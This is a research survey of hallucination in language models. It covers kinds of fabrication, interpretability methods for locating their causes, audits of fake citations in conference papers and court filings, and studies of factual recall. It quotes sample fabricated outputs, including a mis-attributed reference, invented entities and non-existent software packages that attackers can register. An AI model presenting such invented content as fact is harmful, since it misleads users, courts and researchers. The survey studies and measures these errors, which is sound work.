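# Which kinds of fabrication to study when explaining hallucination from inside language models

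## Kinds of fabrication, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from all the text before it. The result is usually fluent and often correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts read just like the true ones. This is usually called hallucination. Interpretability researchers try to explain it by examining the computation inside the model, rather than only comparing the model's answers with the facts. Most of their work on hallucination has used short questions about named people, places and things. It is much less clear how far the findings hold for other kinds of fabrication.

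Researchers disagree on how to define hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative: output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark *HalluLens*, prefer a definition close to the alternative and want to keep hallucination separate from factual accuracy. In one of their examples, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. That answer was false by late 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

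In the broad sense, a hallucination is output stated as fact that is either false or unsupported by anything in the model's training or supplied sources. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model supplies specific content, such as a name, date, reference or step, that it has no basis for. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination in the broad sense but not a fabrication, because the model had a basis for it.

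### Five kinds, with an example of each

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer gives a wrong attribute of a real entity. A short question about one attribute of a named person, place, work or thing tests entity recall.

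*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer questions about invented entities as if the entities were real. One question is "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" No such medicine exists, so any company that a model confidently names is a fabrication. Bang and colleagues give a more conversational example, in which a user mentions Storyhouse, a non-existent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model praises its unique collection of novels.

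Citation fabrication means producing a reference to a work that does not exist, or a reference with false details. A paper accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference cited "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" and credited it to Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett. *MuSR* (2023) is a real paper, but *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the reference omits two of its authors, adds Richardson, who was not one of them, and gives the wrong conference and year. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, has separate labels for omitted authors, altered names and entirely invented author lists.

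A composition failure occurs when a model correctly gives two facts when asked for each alone, but gets a question that joins them wrong. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother is Lula. Stevie Wonder, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity.

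In a made-up example of a reasoning error, a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pens, and 9 pens are broken. A model writes that 17 × 24 = 398 and 398 − 9 = 389, so the shop has 389 good pens. The subtraction is correct, but the final answer is wrong because 17 × 24 is 408.

Some researchers do not count systematic failures of reasoning as hallucinations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, treats them separately on the grounds that they have a different mechanism. They belong in the comparison because other researchers do count them, including Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, and because a general account of hallucination needs to be tested on errors that may have another cause.

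### What differs among them

| Kind | Length of output | Facts needed | Lacks the knowledge, or fails to use it? | Who picks the entity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute of a real entity | A few words | One | Could be either | The user |
| Answer about an invented entity | A few words or a short passage | None exists | Lacks it | The user |
| Citation fabrication | One line with several fields | Several, all about one work | Could be either, field by field | Usually the model |
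| Composition failure | A few words | Two | Fails to use it | The user picks the first; the model must find the bridge |
| Reasoning error | Several lines to several pages | Varies; sometimes only what the question states | Often fails to use it | Usually the user, but the model picks the steps |

The knowledge column is the hardest to fill in. Bang and colleagues distinguish gaps in what a model has learnt from modelling errors, where the output departs from information that was probably in the training data. A fabrication about an invented entity reflects a gap, because there was nothing for the model to learn. In a composition failure, the researcher has already checked that the model knows both facts, which rules out a gap. Ordinary recall errors are harder to classify, because a wrong birthday alone doesn't show whether the date was missing from the training data, the model failed to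 retain it, or the model retained it but failed to retrieve it.

There is also a statistical reason to expect different causes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other things it has learnt. Kalai and colleagues infer from this that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The argument does not apply to 17 × 24, because the answer follows from a rule. They attribute errors on rule-governed questions to a separate cause, the model's poor representation of the rule.

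What a researcher can do depends on the length of the output and on whether the prompt or the model chooses the entity. In a recall question, the researcher knows where the name ends and where the answer begins, so those are two obvious places to look. In a page of reasoning, the researcher first has to find the wrong step. In a bibliography, the model usually picks the work, so the researcher can't know the correct author list in advance. The fields of a reference must also belong together, since a real author, title and year make a false reference if they come from three different papers.

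### How published taxonomies sort the same errors

The scheme closest to these distinctions is in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to detect and correct 11 types of hallucination. Four of these types involve conflict with the real world. A factual recall error affects a single atomic fact, as when a model answers "Where is Messi playing now?" with "Barcelona". A factual inference error involves several facts, such as confusing two periods or reversing cause and effect. A fabricated entity is something the model invents, as when it explains turquoise seas by an underwater crystal network called the Sapphire Lattice. Fictional attribution attaches unverifiable claims to something real. For example, a model says that Mr. Jones in *Animal Farm* represents Tsar Nicholas II, and adds that the Tsar held secret negotiations with the British government.

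These types match the five kinds only loosely. The Sapphire Lattice comes from the model but volor pri octacap comes from the user, and a model could plausibly be good at spotting a strange name in a question and still invent names of its own. Composition failures are closest to factual inference errors, but Xu and colleagues do not require the model to know each fact separately. They put flawed reasoning in a different branch, next to self-contradiction. The 2025 survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* instead counts flawed reasoning as "procedural hallucination" even when every statement in the response is true.

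The labels also describe text and give little information about what produced it. Xu and colleagues define a factual recall error by its cause, the model's inability to recall something. But they made their examples by having GPT-4o edit correct answers to insert an error of the desired type, so no model had to fail at recall to produce them. Similarly, a model trained before Messi left Barcelona in 2021 would be repeating its sources when it gave the Messi answer, so the answer would not be a hallucination by the definition of Bang and colleagues.

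### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the model's internal state at that token, called the hidden state or residual stream. The state passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it.

Two kinds of component add to the state. Attention heads bring in information from the states at earlier tokens. For example, at the end of "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a head can use whatever the model has computed at the song's title. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the state, called its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to the state in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the model converts the state at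 the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a false product in one line becomes an input to the next.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons linked to false references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers with 27,648 feed-forward neurons each, or about 1.77 million in total.

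### Methods for reading the internal state

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The researcher collects many answers, labels each right or wrong, and records the state h at a chosen layer and token. Fitting the probe means finding weights w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b tends to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The researcher then tests the probe on answers not used in the fitting. Chen and colleagues fit a separate probe for each layer and each bibliographic field, and kept all references on the same topic together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not score well by memorising topics. They chose a linear classifier because a more flexible one might compute the label from scattered information, while a linear one succeeds only if the state already holds the information in an easily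 readable form.

Papers usually report a probe's AUROC (sometimes written AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.9, the probe scores the wrong answer higher in nine pairs out of ten. Other papers report accuracy, which also depends on the cutoff for calling an answer wrong and on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

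Researchers can also fit a classifier to individual neurons. For this Gao and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, use a score named CETT, which measures how much one neuron contributes to its layer's output on a given token:

CETT = |a| · ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is the pattern it adds to the state, and y is the total output of the feed-forward neurons in that layer. Gao and colleagues fit their classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons.

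Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network designed to avoid this problem. It learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, a feature that is active on familiar names might be a known-entity signal if it also makes the model more likely to answer than to decline. The names are human interpretations, and the rewriting always loses some of the original state.

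### Methods for changing it

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model, for instance one on "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and one on the same sentence with "Thriller" instead. The researcher copies part of the internal state from the first run, such as the state at the song title in layer 10, into the second run and lets the second run finish. If the answer shifts from Michael Jackson's mother towards Stevie Wonder's, that part of the state carried information about the singer that the model used. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the information travels.

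Neuron scaling is a cruder method in which the researcher multiplies the activations of chosen neurons by a factor and observes how the model behaves. Gao and colleagues use factors from 0, which silences the neurons, to 3. They acknowledge that strong amplification may push the model into internal states it would not normally reach, where odd behaviour proves little. A sensible control is to scale the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

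An attribution graph combines reading and intervening. Researchers replace part of the model with a stand-in built from interpretable features, run one prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph shows these contributions for that prompt only, as weighted arrows between features. Because it describes the stand-in, researchers check a suspected path by suppressing or boosting its features in the original model.

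### Detecting an error and explaining it

A signal can predict an error without helping to cause it. Suppose a set of recall questions covers both famous and obscure people, and the model does worse on the obscure ones. A probe that detects only obscurity will then predict wrong answers well above chance, even if the model never uses that information to choose its answers. The signal can also come after the error. Chen and colleagues take internal states from the tokens of references the model has already written, so a probe may detect traces of a finished mistake as easily as its cause. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction in their own work, where they treat predictive accuracy as evidence of correlation and say a causal claim needs an intervention.

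Intervention does not fully establish why a model fabricates. If silencing some neurons reduces false answers, those neurons affect the error rate, but silencing them may make the model decline more questions of every kind, including ones it would have answered correctly. The model would stop giving the wrong birthday, but researchers would still not know where that date came from. They also cannot simply read the cause from the model's written reasoning, which, as Yu and colleagues warn, is generated text and not necessarily a record of its internal computation.

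The *Nature* paper's method targets confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford group's blog post about the paper, also warns against assuming that a single mechanism produces every sort of wrong answer. Different kinds of error may still share a mechanism, but a detector that fires on both a wrong birthday and a false reference would not be enough to show that they do.

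## Which fabrications are studied and which occur in use

Most of the mechanistic evidence on factual errors comes from short questions about named things, whereas the fabrications that courts and scientific conferences have recorded are mostly false references. There is no count of all the errors that models make in use, so this comparison is inexact.

### The tasks in mechanistic studies

Much of the current method comes from studies of correct answers rather than hallucination. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early and fairly small model, stores facts. They also built CounterFact, a dataset of prompts that each call for one fact, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*,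 traced how models retrieve such facts, using CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly.

Later researchers collected mistakes on the same sort of question. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, predicted errors from how strongly a model attends to the words that constrain the answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated wrong answers where the model lacked the fact from those where it had the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that distinguish familiar athletes, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues also used trivia questions to identify their neurons.

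Some studies look for a more general signal of truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on the internal states of models reading true and false statements. Most of the false statements did not come from a model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on a mixture of trivia, maths and other tasks.

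Several studies depart from the usual focus on single facts. Yang and colleagues study two-step questions, as does *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues study references. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks inside models for signs of error in long reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for hand-written prompts, including one about an invented person and one asking for a paper by a real researcher.

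| Study | Task | Data | Length of answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Complete a sentence with one fact | CounterFact | A word or two | None: mainly correct recall |
| Geva and colleagues, 2023 | Complete a sentence with one fact | CounterFact | A word or two | None: correct recall |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023 | Factual questions with one or more conditions | CounterFact, Wikidata and others | A few words | Mostly wrong facts about real entities |
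| Azaria and Mitchell, 2023 | Read a true or false statement | Statements on six topics | Usually none | Falsehoods mostly supplied to the model |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Answer a misleading question | TruthfulQA | About a sentence | Popular misconceptions |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Two-step questions | Built from Wikidata | A few words | Use of the bridge entity, right or wrong |
| Biran and colleagues, 2024 | Two-step questions | Built from Wikidata | A few words | Composition failure |
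| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Trivia and search questions | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | A few words | Wrong facts, with or without the knowledge |
| Ferrando and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about athletes, films, cities and songs | Wikidata | A few words | Wrong attributes of unfamiliar entities |
| Orgad and colleagues, 2024 | Mixed | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, maths and others | Mostly short | Several |
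| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Mixed | Hand-written prompts | Mostly short | Invented entity, false attribution of a paper |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Problems that need several steps | Maths, science and multi-step questions | Long | Reasoning error |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | Trivia, plus invented names | TriviaQA and others | A few words | Wrong facts, invented entity |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | List references on a topic | 50 topics in computer science | Five fields per reference | Citation fabrication |

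These 14 studies were hand-picked to include well-known work and exceptions to the usual task, so the table shows the range of studies but doesn't cover the whole field. Seven of the studies use only single facts, mostly about named things, and the two mixed studies include such facts. The two-step questions also combine facts about named entities. Only Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues work mainly on output longer than a sentence or so. Since the selection favors exceptions, recall may well take up more than half of the whole field, but we can't establish that from this table.

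The work on reasoning is also newer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. All the studies it cites on hallucination in such models date from 2025, and several compare training methods rather than examine internal states. So interpretability research no longer covers only recall, though recall has been studied for much longer.

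### Why recall is convenient

Short factual questions suit methods such as activation patching, in which the researcher needs a number that shows how much the copied state changed the output. If the answer is one token, that number can be the probability of "French" relative to that of "English", which is easy to compare across layers and tokens. The effect on a page of text is much harder to measure, because once the patched run produces a different word, everything after it may differ too.

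Trivia answers are also easy to label. The datasets include accepted answers, so a program can mark most replies by matching text, although it will sometimes reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. References take far more work to check. Chen and colleagues looked up each generated reference in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly work, then had a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, search the web for those that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%. Checking by hand is slower still. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people took about a month to review 2,530 suspicious citations.

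The third advantage is that recall questions come in matched pairs, like the prompts about "Superstition" and "Thriller". Only the song title differs, so any difference between the two runs must come from the title. Requests for ten papers on a topic can't be paired this way, because changing the topic changes all ten papers.

Some reasoning tasks have these advantages too. A researcher can change one number in an arithmetic problem and calculate the new answer. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) test models in simulated rooms, on chess boards and on records of command-line sessions. In the simulated rooms, the program tracks where every object is, so it can automatically mark answers about what will happen after a fire or flood spreads. Many of the answers are just yes, a number or a coordinate. Liu and colleagues don't examine the models' internals, but their design suggests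 that researchers could study some reasoning errors with short answers and automatic labels.

### False references in accepted papers

Three groups have checked the reference lists of papers that had passed peer review. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, ran its own citation checker on most of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes the results, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives the number of papers affected. Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations from eight conferences in AI and computer security. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked papers from four conferences, including NeurIPS.

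| Audit | Papers checked | What counts as false | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | A citation that GPTZero confirmed as hallucinated | 51 (1.1%), with at least 100 false citations |
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025 | A title with no close match anywhere, confirmed by hand | 604 (1.07%), with 739 false citations; 1.61% in 2025 alone |
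| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from four conferences | A work that does not exist, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security have at least two likely cases |

The third figure is several times the other two, even though it requires two false references per paper instead of one. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Xu, Qiu and colleagues compare only titles, so they would miss the NeurIPS reference to *MuSR* that had the right title and the wrong authors. Russinovich and colleagues compare author lists as well. They also count likely cases, while the other two groups report confirmed ones, so false alarms could explain some of the difference.

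Not all of these references came from a language model. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found untraceable citations in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that starts almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. People also miscopy references, and some of the errors in the study spread from paper to paper. In the study's survey, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. The share of papers with untraceable citations rose to 1.61% in 2025, and this rise is better evidence of the effect of language models than the 2025 figure alone. The comparison is still rough, because the earlier average includes two years when researchers could already use ChatGPT.

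The rates are much higher when models write references directly from memory. Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, which gave 375,440 citations. The share that were invented ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst. The published papers had 739 false citations out of 2.2 million, or about one in 3,000. The two figures measure different things, because most published references never came from a model's memory, and authors and reviewers catch some of the false ones that did.

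The measured error rate also depends on how the researcher counts partial errors. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics and checked all 100 by hand. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. The error rate is therefore 17% if only non-existent works count and 85% if partial errors count too. Niimi also cites earlier figures from Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely invented. None of these figures covers the models of late 2026 or products that search the web before they answer.

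### Court filings

The best-known public record of fabrication in use is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. It held an estimated 712 decisions on 29 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

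Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He warns that this leaves out many fake citations. National trackers can use other rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

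The number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may come from delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 1,390 of the cases in the database were decided in 2026 and 944 in earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older decisions must have been added later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. More careful checking by lawyers would also reduce the number of cases, even if the models had not improved.

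Nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, so these totals can't give an error rate. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The errors in these filings include misrepresented cases and false quotations as well as invented cases. The database entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that a company called LawDistrict classed 53% of 3,609 errors as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. This source is weaker than the database, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but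 if they are roughly right, almost half of the recorded errors were something other than an invented case. A false description of a real case is closer to a wrong attribute of a real entity, though the description may be a paragraph long.

Court records are also little help in studying the model responsible. Social Science Space, a social-science news site, looked at incidents up to mid-December 2025 and found that the model was unidentified in most of them. The errors also don't all come from a model working from memory. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. A study of recall would not cover a tool that finds the right case but misreports it.

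### Software packages and ordinary conversations

Invented software packages are another kind of fabrication that is easy to check. Most programs rely on packages, which are shared code that programmers download by name, and a model may recommend one that does not exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to download it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These results come from test prompts given to models that are now old, so they show that the problem was common in generated code but not how often programmers ran into it.

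*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use with AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from conversations that people had with models in 2023. Its annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of question-response pairs, and in 60.0% of those about maths and numbers. This is some of the most direct evidence that errors outside factual recall matter in everyday use. But the models were weak by current standards, and maths is one of the areas where models have improved most since then.

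*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) covers more ground but uses prompts that the researchers chose. It includes about 150,000 responses from 14 models in nine areas, such as programming and scientific references. Its classification is unusually relevant to mechanism because it sorts errors by their likely relation to the training data: the model reproduced correct information wrongly, repeated false information, or made something up. However, the overall mix of errors depends on how many prompts the researchers wrote for each area.

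In some benchmarks, the mix of errors is unrelated to how often each type occurs in use. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model insert errors into correct text and assigned the type of error at random, so that each type would be about equally common. This makes for a fair test of detectors, but the proportions don't show which errors are common in real use.

### Errors that leave no record

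False references are prominent in these records partly because they are easy to check. Russinovich and colleagues chose citations for this reason, because checking a reference only requires finding out whether it leads to a real work by compatible authors, while judging a technical claim often takes an expert. In court, the opposing side also has a strong reason to look up every case. A wrong birthday in a private chat or a false step in someone's household budget usually goes unnoticed, and a user who does spot it has nowhere to report it. Composition failures are even harder to count in use, because somebody would have to check that the same model could state both facts correctly on their own.

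The mix of errors also changes as models improve. On the simulated rooms in *HalluWorld*, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave false answers to 34.9% of questions that required only reading what was in front of it and to 30.9% of questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.5, tested by May 2026, got only 0.4% of the first kind wrong but 25.3% of the second, a rate about 60 times as high. These percentages come from a controlled test designed by Liu and colleagues, so they are not rates of error in use. But they suggest that a ranking of errors based on conversations from 2023 could be wrong for current models even if its counts were accurate.

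## Experiments on recall of facts about named entities

Researchers first worked out how a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle". Researchers later investigated which part of that process fails when a model names the wrong city. Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they are almost certainly much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

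### Causal tracing

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the Space Needle sentence to introduce causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first run, GPT-2 XL reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the name "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses track of the subject and will probably get the city wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved state, such as the one at "Needle" in layer 15. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the model needed. The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

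indirect effect = P(Seattle, with a noisy name and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with a noisy name)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states just before the answer also helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer from them. The effect at the name was a new finding, and at "Needle" the model has not yet processed the words that specify which fact about the building is needed.

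Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence. To test this, they edited the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their edits usually worked, but this does not show that the edited layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing other parts of a model can also change a fact, as Geva and colleagues point out.

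### The three steps of recall

Geva and colleagues studied how the fact gets from the name to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters. In their account, the model first enriches the subject, then passes on the relation, and finally extracts the attribute.

Enrichment happens at the last token of the name. As "Needle" passes through the early layers, the model adds many kinds of information about the building, whether or not the sentence will need it. Geva and colleagues showed this with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into word probabilities as though it came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.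 This share was close to half in the upper layers. Cancelling the output of early feed-forward layers cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

The relation is the part of the sentence that specifies which fact to retrieve, here "is in downtown". To see when information about the relation reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to the relation words over several neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. When they blocked attention to the name instead, the probability fell by up to 60%, and this drop came from blocking later layers. So the last token seems to receive information about the relation first, and then information about the Space Needle.

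In the extraction step, attention heads in the upper layers pick the requested attribute out of the enriched subject representation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens, in the hidden state at the subject's name, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates rather than copying the strongest one.

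The account has gaps even for correct answers. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no such extraction by attention, and feed-forward layers seemed to supply some of those answers. The steps also overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject had already moved into the relation words before the last token attended to them. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers.

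### Too little knowledge, or the wrong selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used this account to explain wrong answers. They gave three models fill-in-the-blank queries from a set of about 80,000. They classed an error as a failure of extraction if the right answer had been available at the name, meaning that the feed-forward output there ranked it in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer. They classed all other errors as failures of enrichment. For example, a model asked where the Space Needle is would fail at extraction if it retrieved both "Seattle" and "Portland" and then picked "Portland", and at enrichment if it had learnt almost nothing about the Space Needle.

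| Model | Queries answered correctly | Errors from poor enrichment | Errors from poor extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The mix varies a great deal between models. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks general knowledge, but GPT-J did about as well as Pythia, so this can't be the whole reason. The 1% cutoff is also generous, since a token passes for Llama-2 if it ranks in the top 320 in any of 32 layers. A token given an independent random rank in each layer would pass a little over a quarter of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are closely related, so the real chance rate should be lower, but "Seattle" might still pass just because it is a likely word for any American landmark. Some of the extraction errors may therefore be cases of missing knowledge.

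The causal test supports the distinction better. Yu, Cao and colleagues added noise to the name, kept the noise that moved the model towards the true answer, and then swapped individual layer outputs between the noisy and original runs. Early feed-forward layers had the largest effect on enrichment errors, while upper attention layers had the largest effect on extraction errors. They present these effects as heat maps, so there is no single figure to compare with the 8.7 points from causal tracing.

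The two groups of errors also differ in ways that don't depend on the logit lens. In extraction errors, the name was more closely associated with the wrong answer (1.69 on their measure) than with the right one (1.17). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). Adding noise to the name moved the model towards the right answer in 55% of attempts for extraction errors but only 14% for enrichment errors. This fits the idea that a model making an extraction error is already close to producing the right answer. The evidence on confidence is less clear. Yu, Cao and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their averages show slightly more uncertainty for extraction errors (4.76 against 4.54).

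The researchers also used this account to reduce errors. They trained the models to promote the right answer in feed-forward layers and suppress the wrong one in attention. Afterwards, Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions that it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same questions. It also kept more of its earlier correct answers, 95.5% compared with 82.3%. The gain is moderate, and the researchers measured it on questions whose answers they had supplied in training, so it provides little evidence about errors on new facts.

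An error can also start from a real association. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. It has learnt many connections between the two, so recalling Sydney may involve the same steps as recalling Canberra. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues this by separating wrong answers that have a strong learnt association with the subject from those that don't. Internal states for the associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. In LLaMA, detectors that read these states had AUROCs from about chance (0.48) to 0.69 on the associated errors. Errors without an association were easier to tell apart from correct answers.

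On this view, the detectors pick up whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. That would explain why a detector can do well on obscure names and still miss a common misconception. The associated errors resemble the extraction errors that Yu, Cao and colleagues describe, where they also found strong ties between the name and the wrong answer. But the two studies use different tests to classify errors, so the groups may not match closely.

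### Recognising a name and deciding to answer

Failures of enrichment and extraction help explain why a model gives a wrong answer, but not why it answers at all instead of saying that it doesn't know. To investigate this, Ferrando and colleagues studied how models recognise names. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

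They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the state at the last token of each name into features. They gave each feature a separation score, which is the share of known names on which the feature is active minus the share of unknown names. To find a general signal, not one specific to athletes, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers, and in the 2-billion-parameter model the scores levelled off around layer 9.

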